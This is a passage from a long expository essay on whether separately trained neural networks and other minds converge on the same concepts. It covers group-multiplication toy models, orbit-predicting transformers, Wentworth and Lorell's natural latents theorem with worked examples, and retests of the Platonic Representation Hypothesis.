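Card shuffles are a harder case. Five cards can be shuffled in 120 ways, and doing one shuffle after another always has the same effect as a single shuffle. Mathematicians call a system like this a group. They can write each shuffle as a matrix, a square table of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. The simplest useful scheme uses a single number for each matrix, 1 if the shuffle takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. The shuffles of five cards have six basic schemes,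 not counting the one that assigns 1 to every shuffle. The dials are the corresponding schemes for addition modulo 113.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks on seven groups and concluded that all the networks worked by multiplying such matrices. But when they trained the same network on card shuffles 50 times, from different random starting points, it did not always learn the same schemes or the same number of them. Most often it learned two, typically the even-or-odd scheme and one with four rows and columns. It never learned the largest scheme. Chughtai and colleagues distinguish weak universality, the claim that networks draw on one family of methods, from strong universality, the claim that they all learn the same members of that family. Their results support only the weak claim.

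This difference matters more to a translator than the choice of dials, because no symmetry of the card shuffles turns one of the six schemes into another. A network that has learned two of the schemes may therefore contain nothing that corresponds to a third.

Researchers also disagreed about what the networks were doing. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) analysed networks trained on the same task and found a different procedure. In their account, the network sorts shuffles into families, such as all those that move the top card to third place, and works out which family the answer belongs to.

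Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then found a structure that both teams had overlooked, and used it to bring the two accounts closer together. They also proposed that if we understand a network, we should be able to prove how accurate it is without trying every sum. Using their explanation, they could prove an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 per cent of the networks they trained on shuffles of five cards. The earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee.

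Two teams came to rival conclusions about these networks, even though the networks are tiny, their task has a complete mathematical theory, and the researchers could read every number in them. In September 2026, *Math for AI safety* (2026) still listed predicting how often a network will learn each scheme as an open problem.

A network can also look disordered because the researchers are using the wrong tools. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to need every dial at once, which suggested a messy method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that such a network turns multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, after which they repeat. Since 2 is the second power and 6 is the third, their product is the fifth power, which is 5. This matches ordinary multiplication, because 12 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 5. When the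 numbers are arranged in the order of these powers, the network's dials are as tidy as those for addition.

Large language models contain similar shapes. They represent numbers, days of the week and months as loops, according to *The World Inside Neural Networks* by Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI systems. Goodfire traces the loop of months to their order in the world, which leaves patterns in text. But the seven-day week is a human convention, unlike the year, which is a fact of astronomy, so a language model's loop of weekdays gives us no reason to expect one in a mind that has never read human writing.

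### Gravity from three frames

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made a much bolder claim about physics in 2008. In *That Alien Message* he imagines a human civilisation, cleverer than ours, that sees stars flicker in a pattern. The flickers carry one bit per second and form a single picture after about a month and a half. After ten years of study, people are left with two theories, that the picture shows objects in five-dimensional space or that it encodes a cellular automaton. The second picture fits the five-dimensional theory. The third allows them to correct their laws of motion, and the next four bring few surprises. They realise only millennia later that the creatures in the pictures are trying to teach them a word for "rock".

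He concludes that even Einstein made very poor use of his data. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still favor Newton's theory at that point.

The only thing the frames can reveal about gravity is the apple's acceleration. Suppose they are a thirtieth of a second apart and the first catches the apple as it starts to fall. The apple has dropped 0.54 centimetres by the second frame and 2.18 by the third. It falls 1.64 centimetres in the second interval, about 1.1 more than in the first, and that increase gives its acceleration. Einstein's and Newton's theories differ here by about one part in a billion, which over this distance is less than the width of an atom. The frames also can't show that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, because gravity hardly changes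 over two centimetres.

The rest would have to come from the reasoner's own list of simple theories. Yudkowsky appeals to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every theory a computer could run and gives more weight to simpler ones. Minsky's search through the Turing machines is similar but much smaller in scale. General relativity may well appear early on such a list, and to that extent the claim is right. But a reasoner can list a theory without knowing that it is true. In the story, the cleverest people on Earth studied the first picture for ten years and still had two possible theories.

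### Orbits without a force

Neural networks can learn some physical quantities from images. Goodfire trained one to predict the next image of a toy car in a valley after a random push to the left or right. The network's representations of the images lay along a curve, in the order of the car's positions. Moving a representation along the curve made the predicted car move smoothly along the slope, but moving it in a straight line between two points on the curve garbled the image or made the car jump.

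Position is something we can see. Force is not, and a team at Harvard and MIT looked for it in a network that predicts orbits. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted the next positions very accurately. In Newton's theory, those paths follow from a force

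F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its star, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers gave the network some further training so that it would output the force on each planet. If it had been using Newton's law all along, it should have learned this quickly and correctly. Its forces were poor. When a program searched for a formula that would fit them, it found a jumble of terms unlike Newton's, and a different jumble for each sample of solar systems.

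A network can predict orbits well without learning Newton's law of gravity because a planet with no close neighbours keeps to the same ellipse. We can predict where the planet will go next from the shape of the ellipse and the planet's timing, which is how Johannes Kepler described planetary motion about 80 years before Newton published a law of force. Both descriptions correctly predict the next point on an orbit, but we need Newton's law to work out that the force would be a quarter as strong if the planet were twice as far away.

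Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied that the failure came from how Vafa's group had set up the network. Vafa's group had divided space into cells and treated each cell as a separate symbol. Liu and Sanborn's group instead had the network predict positions as continuous numbers, and they added noise to the positions during training so that small errors would not build up. With these two changes, the network learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also restricted its input to the most recent positions, they found quantities inside it that matched Newton's force.

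This reply is good evidence that networks can learn the concept of force from orbits, but weaker evidence that they will do so if left alone. The researchers built in the rule that the future depends only on the present, which is a large part of Newton's physics. They also knew which law they hoped to find. Before they added the last change, the network was already an excellent predictor and had a different, reasonable set of concepts.

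### Two theories of a spring

In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) tested whether pairs of neural networks learn the same theory of physics. Each network had to learn a single formula for calculating how a physical system moves. The researchers trained many copies from different random starting points and compared their formulas. Copies trained on only a few kinds of system could learn different theories. The theories became more alike as the researchers added more kinds, though some copies still formed separate groups. Representations in different models of molecules also tend to become more similar as the models improve.

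Physicists know two standard formulas of this type. For a weight on a spring, with the mass and the stiffness both set to 1, they are

H = ½p² + ½x² and L = ½v² − ½x²,

where x is the weight's distance from its resting point, v its speed and p its momentum. The Hamiltonian, H, adds the energy of motion to the energy stored in the spring, and the Lagrangian, L, subtracts one from the other. Each comes with its own recipe for turning the formula into motion, and both recipes give an acceleration of −x. The networks leaned towards the Hamiltonian when the systems were simple, and towards the Lagrangian as the researchers brought in more complicated ones.

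Physicists can convert one of these formulas into the other, so two minds that used them would agree about everything they could observe. A translator could learn the conversion once and apply it everywhere. But the formulas for the forces in Vafa's network changed from one sample to the next, so a translator would have no single theory of force to convert into Newton's.

### What a correct prediction is worth

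Two minds can make the same correct predictions using different concepts, though they are more likely to share concepts when few other methods work well. There seem to be few good methods for addition modulo 113, and the networks that learn it differ mostly in labels or details. There are many ways to predict the next point in an orbit correctly. *Math for AI safety* notes more generally that two networks can do equally well in training but behave differently on unfamiliar inputs if they have learned different procedures.

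A prediction is better evidence when the question is new. If the orbit network had given the right force for a planet at an unfamiliar distance, its success would have been much harder to explain by ellipses alone. More varied training helps for the same reason. A theory that only has to cover springs can take many forms, and each further kind of system rules some of them out. This also supports a modest version of Minsky's argument. Minds that face the same wide range of problems may well arrive at similar ideas, but a mind that excels at one narrow task may have found a shortcut we would not recognise.

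Such tests are limited by what physicists already know. Vafa's group could test their network on force because Newton had supplied the concept, and they could check its output because they knew the law. If a network predicted something no physicist understands, nobody would know what else to test for. Researchers would then need a reason based on the data themselves, not on a list of human discoveries, to think that a good predictor must contain a particular concept.

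## The natural latents theorem on which concepts must translate

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, has looked for such a reason in the structure of the world. AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything about the system that matters far away from it.
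- Human compatibility: these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: many different kinds of mind learn and use roughly the same summaries.

A gear, for example, consists of a vast number of jostling atoms, but we only need to know its angle to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do.

Wentworth thinks this matters for alignment because people care about things like trees, cars and other people, not about the positions of particles. If an AI has no concept that corresponds to a tree, it is hard even to state a wish about trees in terms the AI uses. If the hypothesis is true, the AI will already have the concept, and we only have to find it. Wentworth hoped to build an "abstraction thermometer", a program that would find the natural concepts in any environment and present them in a standard form. AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John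 Wentworth* (2022), a long interview, covers his wider plan to understand agency in things as different as *E. coli* and financial markets.

The first two claims need experiments. For convergence, Wentworth hoped to prove theorems, and in September 2025 he and David Lorell published one.

### Two agents and a box of gas

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, start from Quine's problem that two models can make exactly the same predictions and still differ completely inside. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and agree on the probability of every combination of observations. Each agent explains the observations with latent variables, quantities that they use in their models but don't observe directly, and Alice's latents may differ from Bob's. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of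 Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could in principle work out the value of hers.

The answer depends on two conditions. A latent L mediates between X₁ and X₂ if it accounts for everything they have to do with each other. Once we know L, learning X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂. In symbols,

P(X₁, X₂ | L) = P(X₁ | L) × P(X₂ | L),

where the vertical bar means "given". A latent is redundant if we can work it out from either part alone. There are then two functions, f₁ and f₂, such that

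L = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions a natural latent. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas. Suppose a sealed box holds a known amount of gas that has had time to settle. Let X₁ be the positions and speeds of all the molecules in a small region at one end, and X₂ the same for a region at the other end.

| Possible latent | Does it mediate? | Is it redundant? |
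|---|---|---|
| The temperature | Yes | Yes |
| The position and speed of every molecule in the first region | Yes | No, the second region doesn't reveal them |
| Whether the gas is above 20°C | No, a very hot first region still suggests a very hot second one | Yes |

The temperature is only approximately redundant, since the molecules in one region may happen to be slightly faster than average. But even a cubic millimetre of air contains about 25 million billion molecules, so their speeds give the temperature to better than one part in a hundred million.

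The temperature mediates because of chaos. Each time two molecules collide, any uncertainty about their motion grows, so an observer who starts with the slightest uncertainty soon knows nothing about where particular molecules are. The observer still knows only the quantities that collisions can't change, namely the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box.

### Why the translation must exist

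The core of the theorem is that any mediating latent determines every redundant latent. Suppose that Alice's latent is redundant and represents whether the gas is hot or cold, and that Bob has an unfamiliar latent that mediates. Suppose also that Bob's latent sometimes takes a value that leaves hot and cold equally likely.

1. X₁ alone settles whether the gas is hot, so X₁ has an even chance of indicating "hot". The same is true of X₂.
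2. Bob's latent mediates, so once we know its value, X₁ and X₂ are independent, like two separate coin tosses.
3. Half the time, then, one of them would indicate "hot" and the other "cold".
4. But they can never disagree, because each always gives the true value of Alice's latent.

Bob's latent must therefore determine the answer. The argument doesn't depend on the chances being even. If they were 90 and 10 per cent, the two parts would still disagree 18 per cent of the time.

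If Bob's latent is also natural, the argument works in both directions. Each latent then determines the other, so Alice and Bob have the same concept under different names.

The proof shows that a translation exists but doesn't supply it. Working it out requires both models, with the observations labelled the same way in each. We can arrange this for two neural networks that are given the same pictures, but not for an alien whose observations we have never seen. Wentworth and Lorell note that two speakers would still have to find out which words stand for which latents.

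### Why nothing weaker is enough

An invented example shows that Alice can't drop redundancy. Two weather stations report each day whether it has rained. Alice believes in an unseen weather front, which is present on half of all days. Each station has a 90 per cent chance of rain when the front is present and a 10 per cent chance when it is absent. Bob doesn't believe in fronts. He thinks it rains at the first station on half of all days, and the second station has the same weather as the first 82 per cent of the time.

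Alice and Bob make identical predictions. Both expect rain at both stations on 41 per cent of days, no rain at either on 41 per cent, and rain at only the first or only the second on 9 per cent each. Bob's latent is the first station's report. It mediates, because once he knows the report, he can learn nothing more about the second station from the first. But if he uses it to guess whether Alice's front is present, he will be wrong one day in ten, so her concept has no exact translation into his.

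Wentworth and Lorell use the same trick to prove that redundancy is necessary. Bob can always choose X₁ itself, or X₂, as his latent. If Alice wants a guarantee that covers every latent he might use, X₁ alone must determine her latent, and so must X₂ alone, which is what redundancy means. A weaker condition might be enough if we knew more about Bob, for instance that he has too little memory to store a whole observation.

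The weather stations have no exact natural latent. For one to exist, both parts must always agree about some fact and be independent of each other once we know it. The two stations' reports sometimes disagree about the rain, and they have nothing else in common.

### Two thousand coin flips

In practice the conditions hold only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure how far they fail. They use bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Let m be the number of bits that X₁ still reveals about X₂ when we know Bob's latent, and let r be the most uncertainty that either part alone leaves about Alice's. The uncertainty about Alice's latent when we know Bob's, written H(A | B), is then limited by

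H(A | B) ≤ m + 2r.

If both errors are zero, so is the uncertainty, and the translation is exact.

In the paper's worked example, a coin has an unknown bias, and every bias from "always tails" to "always heads" is equally likely. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then flips it another 1,000 times. Bob's latent is the bias, and Alice's is the majority result of the first batch. The flips are independent once we know the bias, so m is 0. The first batch determines its own majority exactly. The second batch nearly always has the same majority, and leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first batch's majority.

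A rough check gives the same figure. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the winner is in serious doubt only if the chance of heads is between 0.47 and 0.53. The uncertainty is about one bit for each bias in that range, which covers 6 per cent of the possible biases, so the average over all biases is about 0.06 bits.

The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the winner. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits, so the bound is rather loose.

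### When one side predicts better

A superhuman AI would break the assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions. But they need to agree only about the two parts in question, and for some systems nobody can predict those much better than we already do. Nate Soares, who had pursued a similar idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the gas to make this point in a review of Wentworth's work. Once we understand heat, our best prediction of a given molecule's speed after a long time is a probability distribution that depends on the temperature. A superintelligence can do no better unless it knows the starting conditions precisely enough to simulate every collision.

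Part of the theorem still holds when the AI predicts better. Suppose Bob, but not Alice, has noticed that the box contains two gases, in proportions that vary from box to box. Bob's latents are the temperature and the proportions. Alice's latent, the temperature, is still the same at both ends of the box, so it is redundant by Bob's probabilities as well as hers, and his latents must determine it. But it doesn't determine the proportions. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the worse predictor's concepts can be translated into the better predictor's model. A superhuman AI could have a counterpart for every human concept of this type, along with others that people would find alien.

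The same is true of scientific theories. General relativity predicts more than Newton's theory, but it has to agree with Newton's theory where that theory already predicted well. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists who want their concepts to carry over to later theories should look for natural latents in the parts of the world they already predict correctly. This works only if the later theory also accounts for all the statistical dependence among those parts.

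### Who decides what the parts are

Alice and Bob must also divide the world into the same parts, because whether a latent is natural can depend on the division. Suppose they roll a die of unknown bias. A single roll gives very little information about the bias, so the bias is not redundant across single rolls. But the first 500 rolls and the next 500 give nearly the same estimate of the bias, so the bias is an approximate natural latent between the two batches.

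In 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a critique of Wentworth's programme that included a harder case. In it, two particles on a line are always on the same side of zero. Either particle's position shows which side that is, so this information is redundant. But physicists often describe two particles by their midpoint and the distance between them. In this description only the midpoint shows which side they are on, so the information is no longer redundant.

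Wentworth replied that the universe comes with a strongly preferred division, because causes act locally. It makes no sense, for example, to use variables that mix up the states of five widely separated patches of space, and an evolved mind would not receive observations in that form. How each mind describes a single patch makes no difference to the theorem. One critic remained doubtful, because the midpoint and the distance seemed a reasonable description.

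Wentworth's reply is convincing for objects with plenty of space between them. An alien that can tell two ends of a box apart will probably divide the gas much as we do. The right division is less clear for living things. We can't tell from a single atom whether it belongs to a dog or a cat, so "dog" is not redundant across atoms. We also can't always learn what dogs are like from one dog, since that dog may have three legs. Wentworth therefore takes two large random groups of dogs as the parts, because each group shows that dogs usually have four legs. But a mind would already need something like the concept of a dog to sort animals into such groups.

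### A translation that nobody can compute

Bob's latents must also account for all the information that X₁ and X₂ share, and a real AI's latents may not. The answer to a yes-or-no question contains at most one bit. If Bob's latents leave one bit of the shared information unexplained, m is 1, and the theorem no longer guarantees that he knows anything about the answer. The two halves of a photograph can share thousands of bits, counting lighting, texture and the quirks of the camera, so a network that captured nearly all of them could still leave one unexplained. That bit might have nothing to do with the concept we care about, but the guarantee would still be lost.

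Even an AI that meets the condition may do so in a way that doesn't help us. A machine that stored the position and speed of every molecule in the first region would meet it. The temperature would then be a function of the stored data, but the machine might never have calculated it.

Chan, Lang and Jenner raised a broader version of this objection. Information theory measures how much information something contains, but not how hard it is to extract. Their example is a scrambling function of the type used in cryptography, which is easy to apply and practically impossible to reverse. The scrambled version of a message contains all the information in the original, but nobody can read it. When people say that two minds share a concept, they usually mean that it is fairly easy to translate.

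Wentworth agreed completely and said that he had spent most of the previous month on the problem. The 2025 theorem doesn't solve it, because "a function of Bob's latent" can still mean a function that would take longer than the age of the universe to compute. In late 2025 he still considered the question of which encodings are natural to be one of the problems his programme had to solve.

### Missing experiments

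Some of the earlier criticisms no longer apply, because the 2025 theorem needs only two observations and bounds the error. Wentworth's first theorems were about infinitely many variables or infinite distances. Soares spent many hours on one and could find nothing in it that applied to the finite number of windows in the world. Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that the concepts we care about matter only within a limited range. For example, the speed of a turning gear matters to someone a few feet away but has no effect in another galaxy. Wentworth granted that finite cases were the right ones to study.

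The lack of experiments has been a more lasting complaint. Wentworth had called the hypothesis an empirical claim, but Chan, Lang and Jenner pointed out that almost two years after he announced the project, nobody had run a major test of it. He replied that he had run some fairly simple checks on networks that recognise handwritten digits, and that he was trying to find the right answers quickly rather than to persuade others.

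That is a reasonable way to choose what to work on, but it gives other people little reason to believe the hypothesis. The theorem can't supply one, because it only describes what follows if two minds meet its conditions. It doesn't show that the world is full of natural latents, or that people and machines use them. Wentworth and Lorell offer an informal argument that minds will use them. A natural latent is the smallest summary that accounts for the connection between two parts, so it should appeal to any mind with limited capacity, much as Minsky expected of simple ideas. They also point to evidence that concepts converge. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out most of the likely meanings before they hear the word. Researchers have also measured similarities between separately trained networks.

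At the end of 2025 Wentworth described two ways forward. In the approach he calls territory-first, which includes his work on natural latents, researchers look for properties of physical systems that make certain concepts the best ones for any observer. For example, chaos in a gas makes its energy such a concept. In the mind-first approach, researchers first train several kinds of network on images or video of the real world, then look for regularities in how the networks store what they learn. If researchers could find out how networks encode the structure of their surroundings without first knowing what that structure is, they could learn about natural abstractions by looking inside the networks. Wentworth considers this approach much less developed, and he and Lorell were still looking for their next step.

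### Concepts that depend on goals

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that minds share concepts mainly because the minds themselves are similar. The essay describes a game on a six-by-six board, where each square is black or white at random. A player moves a cursor and can flip the colour of the square under it. One player scores a point for each black square in the top half and each white square in the bottom half. Another scores for white squares around the edge and black ones in the middle. If both have to keep their programs short, the first will probably develop the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "edge" and "middle". They have the same world, senses and limits, and differ only in their goals. A player with unlimited memory might need no concepts at all, because it could store a separate instruction for each square.

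Sensory differences can have the same effect. A system with a black-and-white camera will not learn the concept "blue". The essay concludes that minds will share concepts only if they have similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals, which makes the hypothesis close to trivial.

A defender of the hypothesis replied that different senses matter less as a mind becomes more capable. People can't see radio waves or ultraviolet light, but they found both concepts useful once science had advanced far enough. The defender also accepted that if two minds with broad abilities but different goals failed to converge, this would count against the hypothesis. Such minds could do without natural abstractions only by using enormous computing power or data. Another commenter proposed putting both players on one board. The first player would then also need the concepts "edge" and "middle" to predict the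 second player's moves.

The game is an example of a world without natural latents. Its squares start out random, so knowing one doesn't help predict any other, and there are no correlations for a latent to explain. In such a world, concepts can come only from the players' goals. The parts of the physical world are highly connected, so we can learn little from the game about concepts like temperature or trees. It is more relevant to concepts that pick out what a particular creature wants.

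### Sharks and dolphins

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) takes a position between these two, suggesting that concepts converge in the way animal bodies do. Sharks and dolphins have very different ancestors but similar bodies, because both need to swim fast and the physics of water favours that shape. Squid also hunt in the sea, but they have no backbone and look nothing like a shark. In the same way, the essay suggests, minds with similar problems and surroundings will often arrive at the same concept, but a change in how they are built or trained may lead them to a different one.

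The essay's main evidence comes from programs that recognise images. An ordinary program agrees with people about most pictures, but someone trying to fool it can change a picture of an apple so slightly that people hardly notice, and the program will confidently classify it as a toaster. Fort and colleagues trained programs to classify each picture at several resolutions at once and to give consistent answers. These programs were much harder to fool, and the changes that did fool them made sense to people. For example, a picture of a cloud altered to pass as a mountain had a dark outline, and the white of the cloud had become snow. The programs came much closer to the human concept of a mountain, but only after the researchers changed how the programs processed pictures.

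On this view, natural latents are one important cause of convergence among several. A concept shared by two similar networks may reflect the structure of the world or only the networks' similarity. Someone who works on natural abstractions replied that the relevant pressures are nearly universal, since every mind has to predict well and use its resources sparingly. The commenter conceded that the hypothesis would lose the strength that makes it interesting if minds needed to share more than that.

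The classifiers support the more cautious view. Both versions of the program had to predict well from the same kind of pictures, but they learned noticeably different concepts. However, both were fairly weak and had one narrow task, so they are poor evidence about what a much more capable mind would learn.

### Whether human values would qualify

Wentworth distinguishes the things people value from the values themselves. He has given a chance of 85 per cent or more that the hypothesis is true and that the things people care about are natural abstractions. He is less sure that values are, mainly because they vary so much between cultures. An AI can also have a concept without caring about it. In 2023 Wentworth expected the part about shared concepts to be broadly correct, but he gave a chance of only about 10 per cent that the obvious ways of training an AI would give it the right goals by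 default.

The case for values is strongest for an AI that learns from people. Knowing what people want helps to predict what they will write or do, and the same wishes show up in many separate pieces of behaviour. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* reports that some people believe Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 acquired a fairly general concept of goodness in training. If that concept is natural, a more capable AI should arrive at it too, and it would be safer to let such systems make important decisions.

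Our moral instincts, however, may come from our history as social primates who cooperate in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals. Intelligent insects that lived in colonies of sisters might have no use for our idea of fairness. Even an AI that learned from people might learn the concept "seems good to people" instead of "is good", since the first explains much of what people praise and may be just as natural. Soares expects that once we loosen the definition enough to include windows, many natural abstractions will qualify, and that which of them a mind uses will depend heavily on its design, training and goals. He is therefore less hopeful than Wentworth that the theory can help to describe human values.

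Everyday agreement can't settle the matter. If the concept of goodness is only convergent, an AI's version could match ours in every ordinary case but differ from ours when a powerful system searches for the best possible outcome. Similarly, the image programs recognised apples until someone searched for a picture that would fool them.

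## The Platonic Representation Hypothesis and its retests

Researchers have compared the internal representations of separately trained networks since at least 2015, and Wentworth and Lorell count the similarities among their evidence that concepts converge. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by Huh, Cheung and colleagues at MIT (2024), made the boldest claim based on such comparisons, that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall. Here the shadows are photographs and sentences, cast by the events that people photograph and describe.

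Huh and colleagues expect convergence partly because capable networks have to do many tasks, and fewer representations work well for a hundred tasks than for ten. Size should help too, since a larger network is more likely to be able to learn the best representation. Training also tends to find simple solutions, even though a large network could fit its data in many convoluted ways. Minsky made much the same argument about aliens. The argument applies only to general competence, and Huh and colleagues accept that a system with one narrow job, such as keeping a car in its lane, may rely on a shortcut that no other system uses.

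Huh and colleagues first tested the hypothesis by comparing 78 vision models. The models that did well on many tasks resembled each other, while the weak ones differed from the strong ones and from each other. They then gave vision models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models only the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its map of the captions resembled a vision model's map of the pictures. The highest similarity score was 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 was due to noise or to real differences between the maps.

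### Scoring five pictures

That score is a mutual-nearest-neighbour overlap. For each item, researchers find the k closest items in each model and calculate the fraction of these neighbours that the two lists share. The score is the average of this fraction over all items. Here are two invented models that place five captioned pictures along a line, with k = 1.

| Item | Place in image model | Nearest neighbour | Place in text model | Nearest neighbour |
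|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | dog | 3 | dog |
| dog | 3 | fox | 4 | cat |
| fox | 4 | dog | 0 | cat |
| bus | 9 | train | 9 | train |
| train | 11 | bus | 10 | bus |

The image model puts the dog next to the fox because they look alike. The text model puts the dog next to the cat because people write about both as pets. The models agree about the neighbours of the cat, the bus and the train, so the score is 3/5, or 0.6.

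Two unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on average, where n is the number of items. That is 0.25 here. If we list two neighbours for each item, the score rises to 0.8, and with four it must be 1, because every other item is then a neighbour. The score therefore means little unless we also know k and n. Huh and colleagues used k = 10 and n = 1,024, so unrelated models would average about 0.01. Their best pair of models scored far higher than that, but on average fewer than two of the ten nearest captions belonged to the ten nearest pictures.

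Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, takes all the relations among the items into account. For each model, researchers move the average of all the embeddings to zero and make a table K, in which the entry for items i and j is the product of their embeddings (multiplied coordinate by coordinate and added up). They then compare the two tables:

CKA = Σ K₁(i, j) K₂(i, j) / √(Σ K₁(i, j)² × Σ K₂(i, j)²),

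where each sum runs over all pairs of items. CKA is 1 if one table is a multiple of the other, and rotating either map doesn't change it. The five pictures have a CKA of 0.68, mostly because both models put a wide gap between the animals and the vehicles.

### From a thousand pairs to fifteen million

A sample of 1,024 encyclopedia pictures is so sparse that the nearest neighbour of a sports car may be a lorry in both models. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) added more candidates. With millions of them, the two models may give different but sensible neighbours, such as another car photographed from the same angle for the vision model and a caption about the same make of car for the language model.

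With 1,024 candidates, their pair of models scored 0.135 for ten neighbours and 0.058 for one. With 15 million, the scores fell to 0.008 and 0.001. But two language models, or two vision models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. The score for pictures and captions also held steady if the number of neighbours grew with the sample, so that it always covered the nearest one per cent. The models form similar broad categories but differ in which items they place closest together within them.

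Koepke and colleagues also checked whether newer language models continue the upward trend. They tested 55, including many stronger than any in the original study. Similarity to the vision model levelled off as scores on tests of reasoning and general knowledge increased, but it kept rising somewhat with scores on two benchmarks closer to plain text prediction.

Captions leave out most of what a picture shows, so the shortfall might only reflect missing information. To test this, the team had an AI system describe pictures in up to 500 words. Similarity rose with the length of the description but stopped rising at between 100 and 250 words. By then CKA had reached 83 to 92 per cent of the level found between two vision models, but a stricter measure, which compares the order of all the distances, had reached only 51 to 58 per cent. Different language models ordered the descriptions within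 a category in almost the same way. The fine structure is therefore consistent among language models but differs from that among vision models. Koepke and colleagues compare this to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's view that each animal lives in its own perceptual world, made of warmth for a tick, for example, or echoes for a bat.

### Shuffling the captions

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two reasons large networks can also look alike that have nothing to do with what they have learned. The first is width. In a space with many more dimensions than there are items, random points are all about equally far apart, and each is similar only to itself. Any two sets of such points match well, so CKA rises with the width of the networks even if they are unrelated. The second is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one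 network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so with two 30-layer networks there are 900 chances to get a high score by luck.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that each picture had a random partner, and repeating the whole procedure, including the search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles they knew what score mere luck would exceed only 5 per cent of the time. If the threshold is t and the real score is s, the corrected score is

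(s − t) / (1 − t),

or zero if s is below t. A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25, for example, becomes 0.20.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models and the original 1,024 captioned pictures. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability was 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 afterwards. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The models also differed in how far away they placed the neighbours they had in common. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks are converging on which inputs are near each other.

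Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about one per cent of the sample, so the neighbourhoods that survived the correction are broad categories. In their view, the agreement Gröger's group calls local is the same coarse agreement that fades in a denser sample.

### Spanning trees

Gröger's group compared a local measure that ignores distances with global measures that depend on them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of scale from the effect of using distances. Its global measure that ignores distances is based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. In the image model above, the tree links cat–dog, dog–fox, fox–bus and bus–train. In the text model, it links fox–cat, cat–dog, dog–bus and bus–train. The trees share two of their four links, so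 the overlap is 0.5.

On the same 204 pairs of models, with the same correction for chance, tree overlap was significant every time and generally rose with model size. You et al. concluded that global structure converges after all. They then weighted each shared link by how closely its length matched in the two models. At a moderate setting, a link whose length differed by 10 per cent (after rescaling) counted as only 0.39 of a link. This reduced the neighbour score to 39 per cent of its original value and the tree score to 35 per cent. At a setting ten times stricter, both fell below 6 per cent, and larger models had little advantage left. On this account, networks increasingly agree about which items belong together but agree much less about how far apart they are.

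Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, showed that a tree reveals less about global structure than it seems to. Every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. Both shared links in the five-picture example are nearest-neighbour links. In the real models, such links made up about 88 per cent of the shared links, so tree overlap mostly measures the same thing as neighbour overlap with k = 1. The models also shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this sharing increases with model size.

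They also found a problem with the shuffling correction. The chance level of CKA varies from layer to layer and is highest in layers that spread their information over many dimensions. When researchers correct the best score among all layer pairs, they in effect subtract the highest chance level, even if the best score came from other layers. If that chance level grows faster than the score as models get larger, the correction can reverse a trend. The table gives the rank correlation between CKA and language model size in four model families, where 1 means that similarity rises with every step in size.

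| Family of language models | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues chose the layers in advance, either halfway through the network or at the end, the trend stayed positive in all four families after the correction. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question. The trends for LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA rest on very little evidence, with only three model sizes each.

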